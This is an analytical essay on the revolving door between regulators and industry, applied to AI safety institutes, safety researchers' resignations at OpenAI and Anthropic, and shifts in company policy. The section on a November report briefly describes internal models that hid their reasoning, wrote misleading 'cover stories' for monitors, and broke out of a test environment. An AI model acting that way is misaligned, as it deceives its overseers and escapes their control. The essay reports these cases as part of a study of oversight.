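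The study's main weakness is that it starts only after the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to help a company would do best to drop the investigation before then, and the SEC publishes no data on companies it investigated but did not charge. deHaan and colleagues also found some weaker enforcement by lawyers who later joined specialist firms, if the lawyers were based in Washington or the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

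In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators and found that regulators left for banks more often when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency, regulators should have left less often at those times. The economists thought that strict enforcement teaches regulators complicated rules, which makes them more valuable to banks.

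*Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a summary for Liberty Street Economics, cautions against treating the findings as conclusive. The data can't show whether the regulators who left were the strict ones. A bank in trouble with its regulator may need more staff who understand regulation, and hire whoever is available.

Agency heads who have worked in business also tend to be strict. In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied the heads of 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. About 69% had worked in the private sector before taking the post, and 64% did so afterwards. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under heads with private-sector careers, and the penalties were nearly six times as large. Their rules were also longer and more complex, which benefits heads who might later be paid to advise companies on them. Penalties are a rough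 measure, however, because one very large settlement can account for most of an agency's total in a year.

### Officials who favoured future employers

Many US patent examiners, who decide whether to grant patents, leave to work for the law firms that file applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. In a 2024 revision, they found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Later patents cited these patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that they were weaker.

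The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical group, so examiners could not have produced this result by picking the easy ones. But firms might have hired examiners who already liked their work, in which case the hope of a job would not have affected decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore also looked at other firms that an examiner might have hoped to join. Examiners were more generous to firms in the same postcode area as the one that eventually hired them, and to firms near their old university, whose location helped to predict where they would later work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

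Fondness for a place could explain part of this. An article on the revolving door from Chicago Booth, a business school, describes separate research in which credit analysts who had moved away from their home state rated its bonds more generously than analysts who still lived there. The researchers attributed the difference to happy memories rather than job hunting. But fondness doesn't explain why examiners' generosity rose and fell with the job market, or why examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no preference for firms near their old university.

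US states regulate insurance through commissioners, who order examinations of insurers' finances. Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced the careers of 271 commissioners from 2000 to 2018 and found that 37% went to work in the insurance industry after leaving office. While in office, this group ordered 9% fewer examinations a year than the other commissioners. Their examinations were also 7% less likely to force an insurer to correct its accounts.

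Insurance commissioners who later joined the industry ordered more examinations in their last year in office, but the examinations were less likely to have bad consequences for the insurer. Tenekedjieva suggests that they used these examinations to introduce themselves to prospective employers. During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers in states with such commissioners overstated their financial strength by up to 10%.

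The prospect of an industry job seems to explain at least part of these commissioners' leniency. Tenekedjieva studied 14 changes to state laws on the jobs that former commissioners could take. When the laws became stricter, commissioners who later joined the industry examined insurers more often and demanded more corrections in the examinations where they had most discretion. A selection effect, rather than co-optation, could also link leniency to later jobs if these commissioners had always sympathised with insurers, but sympathy alone would not have changed with the law.

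Credit rating agencies are private companies, but investors and regulators rely on their opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Analysts gave inflated ratings to companies they were about to join, by about a fifth of a step on the rating scale according to Chicago Booth, but not to other companies. The effect is small, and could have arisen without analysts trying to please their future employers. Ben Lourie, who found a similar pattern among stock analysts, pointed out that a company has little reason to hire somebody who thinks poorly of it.

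In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found evidence for both quid pro quo and human capital among the same people. She matched the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's, a large rating agency, to 24,406 ratings of complex securities. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at a leading investment bank. When such jobs became easier to get, the analysts' accuracy improved. Leniency did not help them get hired by banks in general. But analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's securities were more likely to end up at that bank, so an analyst may be careful with most ratings and lenient toward one bank.

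### US rules and how officials respond to them

US law restricts what former officials can do in their next job more than which job they can take. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* (2019) lists the main restrictions. Former officials may never represent a private party before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or lawsuit, in which they were substantially involved. If the matter was under their responsibility but they were not substantially involved, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department for a year, and very senior ones may not lobby high-ranking officials anywhere in the executive branch for two years.

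An official can therefore usually join a company soon after leaving the government and advise it privately. A separate law stops officials from working on matters that affect a company they are already negotiating a job with, but it doesn't cover companies they only hope to join.

A one-year lobbying restriction applies to senior federal staff whose basic salary reaches a set level, which was $172,400 in 2021. SEC staff were exempt until 2014. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll records covering 22 million federal employees and found unusually large numbers of staff paid just under the threshold at some agencies. At the SEC, this cluster appeared only after the exemption ended. Employees approaching the threshold accepted fewer promotions and smaller raises, although they had previously done better than their colleagues. This shows that some officials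 were willing to give up pay and promotion for the sake of a future job.

In their October 2023 summary, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 49% of staff at the 33 affected agencies responded in this way, each giving up about $6,400 a year. Their July version put the share at 31% and the cost at $11,000, so the clusters are better established than the exact figures. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found a similar pattern among congressional staff, who kept their salaries below the level that would have barred them from lobbying their former employers for a year.

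Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with clusters imposed fewer and lighter rules. This is weaker evidence of leniency than their test within the SEC, because agencies differ in many other ways and a lighter rule may be a better one. After the restriction took effect at the SEC in 2014, lawyers paid above the threshold, who now had less to gain from leaving, took more enforcement actions.

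That result seems to contradict deHaan and colleagues' finding that the SEC lawyers with the best job prospects were the toughest, but both can be true. Law firms may hire the most capable lawyers, who win the biggest cases, and the hope of being hired may still make those lawyers slightly gentler. Comparing lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed can't detect this effect, because it doesn't show how the same people would have acted with no job in prospect.

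Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a mathematical model of officials' choices to estimate the effects of changing the rules.

| Change to the rules | Change in leniency | Change in people willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year restriction | rises by 1.7% | rises by 0.2% |
| Extend it to two years | falls by 0.5% | falls by 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | falls by 50% | falls by 4.1% |

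On these figures, longer restrictions would have little effect, partly because more officials would keep their pay under the threshold, while better supervision would have a large effect but reduce recruitment. These are predictions from a model, not the results of real reforms, and earlier versions gave different numbers. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), an April version predicted that abolishing the restriction would raise leniency by almost 3%. Tenekedjieva found a bigger response to real changes in state law, perhaps because an insurance commissioner has more personal power than most federal staff.

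Companies can also benefit from former officials after hiring them. Emery and Faccio examined the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts at 12,869 firms. More than half of the firms had at least one person in such a post who had worked for a federal agency. In the years after a firm appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years earlier. There was no such increase when the person had left the agency longer ago.

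Emery and Faccio think the firms mainly wanted up-to-date knowledge and contacts. They found a similar rise in contracts in the year before the move, as would be expected if officials were trading contracts for jobs, but the rise was no larger for the most powerful officials. The appointments also cost taxpayers more. Firms became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts afterward, and the price increases from renegotiation were 24% larger. Simple contracts accounted for most of this, so the firms were not just hiring experts for unusually difficult projects.

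### Why the studies disagree

Tenekedjieva thinks insurance commissioners are unusually lenient because they work for states, which tend to be softer on industry than the federal government, but patent examiners are federal employees and also looked lenient. Thomas Wollmann, who co-wrote the patent study, wondered whether private rating agencies do better because bad ratings would lose them business, but SEC lawyers work for the government and looked tough.

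The more useful difference is probably whether other employers can see a lenient decision. Suppose that favouring a company raises an official's chance of a job there by a. If others notice, the damage to the official's reputation lowers their chance of a comparable job elsewhere by b. If v is the probability that others notice, leniency improves the official's prospects only when

a > v × b

Suppose leniency toward a possible employer raises an official's chance of being hired by 5 percentage points, and being noticed lowers that chance by 20. Leniency then helps the official on average if the probability of being noticed is below 25%. That probability is low for a patent examiner, whose supervisor is supposed to review each decision but usually has little time to do it. It is also low for an insurance commissioner, because nobody sees the decision not to order an early examination. Leniency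 is easier to notice at Moody's, where a separate team revises ratings and investors eventually learn which securities failed. It was also easier to notice among the SEC lawyers, who argued their cases in public.

Officials must also have enough discretion to favour a future employer. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) argues that junior SEC lawyers can rarely do so because several layers of staff review each decision. Cox and Thomas worried more about division heads, who decide what the agency works on. The SEC used to promote most of them from its own staff but has increasingly recruited them from the private sector since the late 1990s.

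An explanation based on visibility and discretion fits most of these findings, but only in hindsight, and it fits the SEC's response to the 2014 restriction less well. It also doesn't account for cultural capture, which can occur without officials weighing their job prospects.

### The AI institutes

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither institute began as a regulator, since neither could fine a company or block a release. Their staff therefore had less to offer a future employer than an insurance commissioner does.

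In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, including crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for security risks, but it would also be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

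The new missions are closer to what AI companies wanted, but they are not evidence that the institutes' staff were co-opted, because elected governments made the changes and can do so whatever the staff think. A researcher who disagrees with the new mission but carries it out has been overruled rather than co-opted. The change could still affect opinion inside the institutes if the people who cared most about the old mission leave, or if those who stay come to think, without new evidence, that the work they dropped was never important.

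People have moved in both directions between AI companies and the government institutes that test their models. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, had earlier led research at OpenAI on getting language models to do what people intend. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the institute's UK counterpart, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025 and then joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested. Jasmine Wang worked at the UK institute before joining OpenAI, which later dismissed her. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the UK institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025.

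These examples show that people move between government and industry, but not that this changed anyone's decisions. Kelly left just after a change of president, and Duchin and Wang found that moves between government and business are 86% more likely when the presidency changes party. Nobody has published evidence that she was lenient towards Anthropic. DeHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who had previously worked for private firms were neither tougher nor softer than their colleagues, although the researchers had data on only 195 combinations of lawyer and case.

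Research on other regulators suggests looking at AI testers' discretion and their job prospects. Testers make decisions that outsiders rarely see, such as how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something. If a tester stops after one week when three would have revealed a dangerous ability, the report may still look normal. There are also only a few frontier AI companies, so a tester who wants to work on the most capable models could have a strong reason to favour one of them, or at least not antagonise it.

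Finding a serious flaw demonstrates a tester's skill to potential employers, so if the human capital theory holds for AI, testers have an incentive to look hard for flaws. They would gain much less by arguing that a flaw should delay a release, since that hurts the company without demonstrating technical ability. The institutes could then produce excellent findings but hesitate to recommend delays. No study has tested this.

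Dependence on access may put more pressure on officials than the hope of a company job. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release, and late that year the institute and its UK counterpart jointly tested new models from both companies. These arrangements were voluntary, so a tester who expects a harsh report to lose the institute its access next time has a reason to soften it, even with no intention of leaving government. Kwak noted that an agency acting in good faith can depend on an industry for information it is unable to check sceptically.

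The companies also need the institutes. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons that companies can't get elsewhere, and a company that shut out official testers after a bad report would attract suspicion. How much a tester can safely publish therefore depends on whether the public would find out that the company had withdrawn access.

There seems to be no published count, for 2025 or 2026, of how many people moved between these institutes and AI companies. Journalists report the famous cases, but not the researcher who returned to a university. A useful count would include everyone who left, where they went, and how many had tested their new employer's models. It would show how common the moves are, but not whether testers favoured their future employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism because the patent office records which examiner handled each application,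 whereas the AI institutes usually publish their results as a team. If the institutes recorded who made the main judgements in each test, researchers could check whether testers were gentler with companies that later hired them.

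## Resignations and dismissals as evidence

Officials who move to AI companies rarely attract attention, but a safety researcher who resigns in protest makes headlines. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives reasons to be careful about treating such resignations as a direct test of co-optation, even though the person who leaves has plainly not given in. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives their complaints time to work.

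Hirschman wanted to explain why the Nigerian railways ran badly even though lorries competed with them. He concluded that the competition was part of the problem, because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries and the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. An AI company may have the same problem if its most worried employees leave first.

An AI researcher who resigns still lives in the world that the company might endanger, unlike a railway customer who escapes bad trains by switching to lorries. Hirschman thought that in such cases leaving makes sense mainly as a way of fighting from outside. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Hirschman also pointed out that protest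 gets much of its force from the possibility of leaving. He cited Thomson's account of the Vietnam officials and argued that dissenters who accept a recognised role as the in-house critic have given up their best weapon, the threat to resign.

Giving up a lot to leave is good evidence that a person's views survived, but not of why they left. Speaking up is better evidence when the person stays and says something the employer doesn't want to hear, because then both their views and their conduct have held up. Silent loyalty is the hardest to interpret, because someone waiting for a better moment to object behaves just like someone who no longer has an objection.

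### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then (Hetzner 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Within 10 months both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

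| Person | Left in 2024 | Work at OpenAI | Reason given in public | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | February | Superalignment researcher | "No comment" at first, later criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety | Testified to a US Senate subcommittee |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April (dismissal) | Superalignment researcher | OpenAI said he had leaked information, which he disputed | Started an investment fund |
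| Daniel Kokotajlo | April | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Ilya Sutskever | May | Chief scientist | A project that was personally meaningful | Founded Safe Superintelligence, an AI company |
| Jan Leike | May | Head of alignment | Safety was losing out to products | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August | Co-founder and research leader | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on work | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company |
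| Miles Brundage | October | Adviser on readiness for AGI | Wanted independence and fewer limits on publishing | Founded an institute for auditing AI companies |

The reasons for leaving vary a good deal. Schulman said that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research, and Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. Fortune (2024) reported that Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August, told the New York Times that he objected to OpenAI's use of copyrighted data and had decided that chatbots did more harm than good. His objections were moral but had little to do with losing control of AI.

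Leike gave the fullest public explanation. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to study how to control very capable AI. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for "quite some time" and had reached a breaking point. He said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not ask his colleagues to resign too, but told them that they could change the company's culture and that he was counting on them.

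thezvi, in *OpenAI*, a long post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz from the same week, reprints Leike's statement along with the company's replies. Altman wrote that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman then published a longer answer, which listed the company's past safety work and said that releases might have to wait until models met its safety standard. It did not mention the computing power.

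TechCrunch reported that OpenAI often turned down its Superalignment team's requests for even a fraction of the promised 20% of computing power. If so, this looks like formal co-optation in Selznick's sense, because OpenAI gave worried researchers a department and a public promise but not the computing power to do the work. A more mundane explanation is that computing power was scarce for everyone after ChatGPT became popular. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the 2023 level is less than 1% of the total three years later. Breaking even this promise would show that the team was a low priority, but not that OpenAI's leaders ever meant to deceive.

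In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff were left. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". The estimate is rough, and Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so he must have relied partly on friends who were still there. OpenAI defended its safety record in reply but did not offer a different number.

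Goldman and thezvi together name 15 people who had worked on safety at OpenAI and left by then. Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Leike all criticised the company in public that year, but most of the others said little about why they left. OpenAI's exit agreement discouraged criticism until late May, so the others' silence is weak evidence that they were content.

### Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

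Two researchers left on the same day in February 2026 for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma had spent two years at Anthropic, where he built defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. In his resignation letter, posted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, not only from AI, and that he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He planned to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

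Sharma also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Insiders seldom describe such pressure on themselves, but he gave no examples. He had set out his concerns in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but said confidentiality agreements kept him from sharing them. Readers therefore know that he felt pressure, but not what it was or whether anyone gave in to it.

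Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, after two years of helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift* quotes her as having once believed she could help AI's builders "get ahead of the problems it would create". By the time she left, she thought OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to answer.

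Hitzig feared that a company paid by advertisers would eventually manipulate people using what they confide in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs. She did not object to advertising as such. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated principles but worried about later ones, because the business would give the company "strong incentives to override its own rules". Outsiders can check this prediction by comparing OpenAI's later advertising with the principles it published.

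Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

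Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, whose shares might have gained if Anthropic slowed down. But he attacked both companies, so it is hard to see his post as an attempt to make money.

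He was not a typical safety-minded insider either. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and critics stressed that he had never worked on safety and had only just joined Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His case therefore shows that someone doing ordinary capabilities work became alarmed, but it provides very little evidence about misconduct at Anthropic.

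### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

The replies to Coxon are more useful for judging co-optation than the resignation itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called the account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

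Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) includes similar statements from others. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that such fears were common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was unsure about literal extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving.

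These people hold valuable shares, work long hours among like-minded colleagues and mostly expect to keep their jobs, yet they say that their employer's product might kill everyone. Hubinger's estimate is at least as high as those of people outside the companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. So pressure inside Anthropic does not seem to have made Hubinger complacent.

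Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If owning shares simply made people less worried, the opposite should be true, since senior staff usually own the most. But this is one person's impression, and selection could explain it, because the founders were already worried when they started the company.

Zeteo asked why the staff had taken so long to speak. Some of them already had, in the July letter on pacing AI development, which more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed. Zeteo also doubted that Thomas and his colleagues would burn their equity once Anthropic's shares went on sale. That is a fair challenge to the wording, but Thomas can't be tested on it because nobody can get a 1% better chance of survival by destroying shares. A researcher who wanted to show the same willingness could give up equity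 for a smaller good, such as the freedom to speak without contractual limits.

Agreeing with Coxon also turned out to be fairly safe at Anthropic. Five days later Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disputed, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a personal blog (paddo, 2026). The staff who replied to Coxon could not have been sure that Amodei would agree, but they knew that their chief executive often spoke of catastrophe. The same statements would have been much riskier at a company that denied the danger, and so better evidence of independence.

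paddo noticed that the two men agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. Coxon thought that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, and that a private company should not decide to begin the endgame. Amodei wrote that pacing the technology does not mean halting training. paddo concluded that agreement had cost Amodei nothing, which seems too harsh given the sacrifices that Shaya Zarkesh listed in his letter. But agreeing about the danger and building anyway is what competitive framing would lead one to expect.

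The size of Coxon's audience does not show whether he was right. His post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's in 2024 and 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg attributes this reach to timing, because most of the American public had turned against new data centres during 2026. He also describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones. One may have affected the staff too, since Wang replied only after Hubinger and others had made it normal to agree.

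### The November report

By late November, the worry had shifted from future models to existing ones. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said these models were far more powerful than any on the market and were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

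Some staff thought that researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about keeping the best models for internal use. This idea reflects alarm about the models but also suits the company, which would keep its most valuable tool to itself and could use it to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

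Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and some feared those executives would choose profit. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had recently delayed pretraining for security reasons.

The sources were anonymous, and some worked outside the two companies. Journalists also hear more often from unhappy staff than from contented ones. Even so, the report is good evidence that some people stayed but kept their doubts, and that they did not think internal channels were enough. In Hirschman's terms they used voice, but they spoke anonymously to a reporter instead of to a manager. Anonymity protects them from punishment, but it also means no executive has to answer a particular person.

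### What leaving shows about the people who left

Whether an insider left or stayed is an imperfect guide to whether they kept their principles. Kokotajlo is the strongest case of leaving on principle, because he was ready to lose most of his family's wealth. Yet he told Goldman that he had begun to think about leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and wished he had left then. By his own later judgement, he stayed about five months too long. He may have resisted co-optation of his views but been slow to act on them, like Thomson's officials in the effectiveness trap.

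Other people leave because they lose an argument, a budget or a leader's trust. Vox's sources said that safety-minded employees had gradually lost faith in Altman, so some of them may have objected to him rather than to building AGI. Leike publicly asked the board to resign over Altman's dismissal, and six months later he resigned over OpenAI's priorities. In between, he changed his mind about how far OpenAI's leaders would act on the danger, but his view of the danger itself need not have changed.

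Dismissals are weaker evidence about the insider than resignations, because the company makes the decision. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 and three more safety staff in October 2026. A dismissed employee may have resisted pressure, broken a sensible rule, or both. If outsiders can find out what the person did, the dismissal mostly shows what the company will tolerate.

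Sceptics also doubt that the leavers were as frightened as they implied. One commenter whom thezvi quotes thought that people who really expected disaster would break their contracts and disclose everything they knew instead of posting cryptic farewells. That argument holds for someone certain of catastrophe next month, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten over a decade may sensibly keep their savings, obey the law and preserve their credibility for a time when disclosing a particular fact would change a decision.

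### How departures change the people who remain

Each departure also changes the group that stays. Kokotajlo warned Goldman that the majority's opinion and people's incentives shape which views a company considers reasonable, so it was no surprise when staff concluded that humanity would benefit if their company won. If he is right, losing worried colleagues removes their say in decisions and also makes the same worry sound stranger when the next person raises it.

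Growth can have the same effect without any departures. In November 2023, 30 of OpenAI's 770 employees, about 4%, worked on AGI safety. By September 2024, 16 of them remained, about 1% of a staff of about 1,700. If all 30 had stayed, growth alone would have reduced their share to less than 2%.

The pattern may also repeat. Some of OpenAI's early safety staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and their replacements left in 2024. One observer quoted by thezvi imagined a cycle in which leaders who sincerely don't want a disaster hire a safety team, dislike its bad news, sideline it, see it leave, and try again with a new structure. OpenAI did create a new safety committee in May 2024 after it dissolved the superalignment team, but companies reorganise for many reasons.

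OpenAI did not become quiet after its loudest critics left, contrary to what Hirschman's railway theory predicts. Hundreds of its employees signed a petition on pacing AI development in 2026, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed the July letter. Kokotajlo said that some members of the dissolved team had moved to other teams where they could continue similar work. Either the departures removed fewer worried people than the headlines suggested, or newer staff became worried because of what they saw, probably including the models that broke out of their test environment. The second explanation would mean that evidence can undo some of the effects of selection, though slowly.

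### Moving to a rival

Four of the seven people in the table above went on to build AI at another company or to invest in the industry. Sutskever started a new AI company, Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner's fund bets on AI's progress. Several lesser-known people who left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, also went to Anthropic. Critics say that such people objected to their employer but not to the race to build AI, and that their move gave a competitor better researchers and a better reputation, which gave OpenAI another reason to hurry.

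Defenders answer that a job at a more careful company is a reasonable choice for someone whose complaint was carelessness. Leike's new team at Anthropic was to study much the same problems as his old one. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, argued that Leike's move might make a company's commitment to safety matter in the competition for researchers, alongside pay and computing power. If so, OpenAI's leaders had a commercial reason to treat their next safety team better. Lazzaro also suggested that disappointed researchers might go into government, where salaries are much lower.

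The incentive works only if companies notice why people leave and the rival is more careful. It works badly if people choose a company for its reputation and cannot check it. People who have worked at more than one company provide some evidence. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic and found that his new colleagues understood the stakes better, but concluded that they were still racing. His account supports both the defenders' claim that the companies differ and the critics' claim that the difference does not end the race.

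Neither side's argument covers the harm that can come from worried people gathering at one company. If the main danger comes from whichever company leads, it helps to have the most careful people there. If it comes from the least careful company near the frontier, these moves make things worse, because they leave that company with the fewest people who will object. Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may have made Anthropic safer and OpenAI more dangerous.

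Financial incentives also make resignations harder to interpret. People who change companies lose their unvested shares but usually get a new grant. Anthropic was worth about $18 billion in early 2024 and $1.5 trillion at its IPO, so a move there that looked like a sacrifice may have paid very well, although the company issued many new shares in between. The people who moved could not have known this, but a move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 is still poor evidence that somebody has stayed free of financial pressure. Leaving the industry, or going to a nonprofit as Kokotajlo and Brundage did, is better evidence.

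### What a proper count would need

Estimating a rate of co-optation from these stories requires knowing about the people who never left. Suppose 30 people join a company to make AI safer. Eight later resign over safety and six leave for other reasons. Of the 16 who stay, six criticise the company openly and ten say nothing. The public record would be the same whether all ten were still as worried as ever or had all changed their minds. Even if everybody who left was as worried as when they joined, the share of the original 30 whose views changed could be anything from none to a third. A researcher would also have to find out why any of the ten changed their minds, since some may have seen good evidence.

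The count would also need to allow for ordinary turnover. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, 14 of about 30 left in roughly eight months. At a normal rate of, say, 15% a year, about three would have left in that time. To explain all 14 departures, the ordinary rate would have to be about 61% a year. The number of departures was therefore unusual, but safety need not have been the reason. OpenAI had just been through a fight over its leadership, and in September 2024 its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior research leaders announced their departures on the same day without giving safety as the reason. The departure rate should be compared with that of OpenAI's capabilities researchers who had joined at about the same time and held similar shares. If they left just as often, the departures were not a judgment on safety.

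A researcher would have to record what each person gave up and when. Resignations that cluster just after a vesting date or a share sale would suggest that equity delays exits, even among people who had decided to leave long before. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares vested, which made Coxon's timing unusual.

People's private reasons for leaving may be the hardest evidence to collect. Sutskever praised Altman's leadership in his farewell, but later testified in a deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. People who leave may be polite because they are about to raise money, look for a job or sell shares, or dramatic because they want publicity. An outside researcher who followed staff over time could ask leavers for their reasons in the week they left and again two years later.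 The researcher should also interview staff who seriously considered resigning but stayed, since they could describe what kept them there.

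## How safety-founded companies changed their positions, 2023 to 2026

People who resign often keep their reasons private, but companies leave a dated public record in their testimony to legislators, comments on bills and safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised from the start to make AI safe, so their founders are the most powerful safety-minded insiders. A company can change its position without any founder changing their mind, for example because politics has changed what it can hope to achieve. To judge whether co-optation explains a change, it helps to ask what reason the company gave, whether that reason was new, and who benefited.

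### OpenAI and licensing

Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort to build AI above a certain capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Two years later, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe and adopt a heavy-handed system of government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

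Cruz's question was loaded, and someone could oppose heavy-handed approval but still favour licences for a few very capable models. Altman did not make that distinction, and OpenAI's letters and submissions had moved in the same direction. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill covering the AI models that cost the most to train, saying it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government from state laws, and warned that burdensome state rules would help China.

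Politics and OpenAI's own interests explain this change better than new evidence about the danger does. In 2023 senators of both parties were asking companies how to regulate AI, but by 2025 the Trump administration wanted fewer rules, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong, cheap model. Licensing might have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals in 2023, but in 2025 it would mostly have delayed OpenAI's own releases. The evidence can't explain the change, because it had become more worrying. In February 2025 OpenAI itself reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

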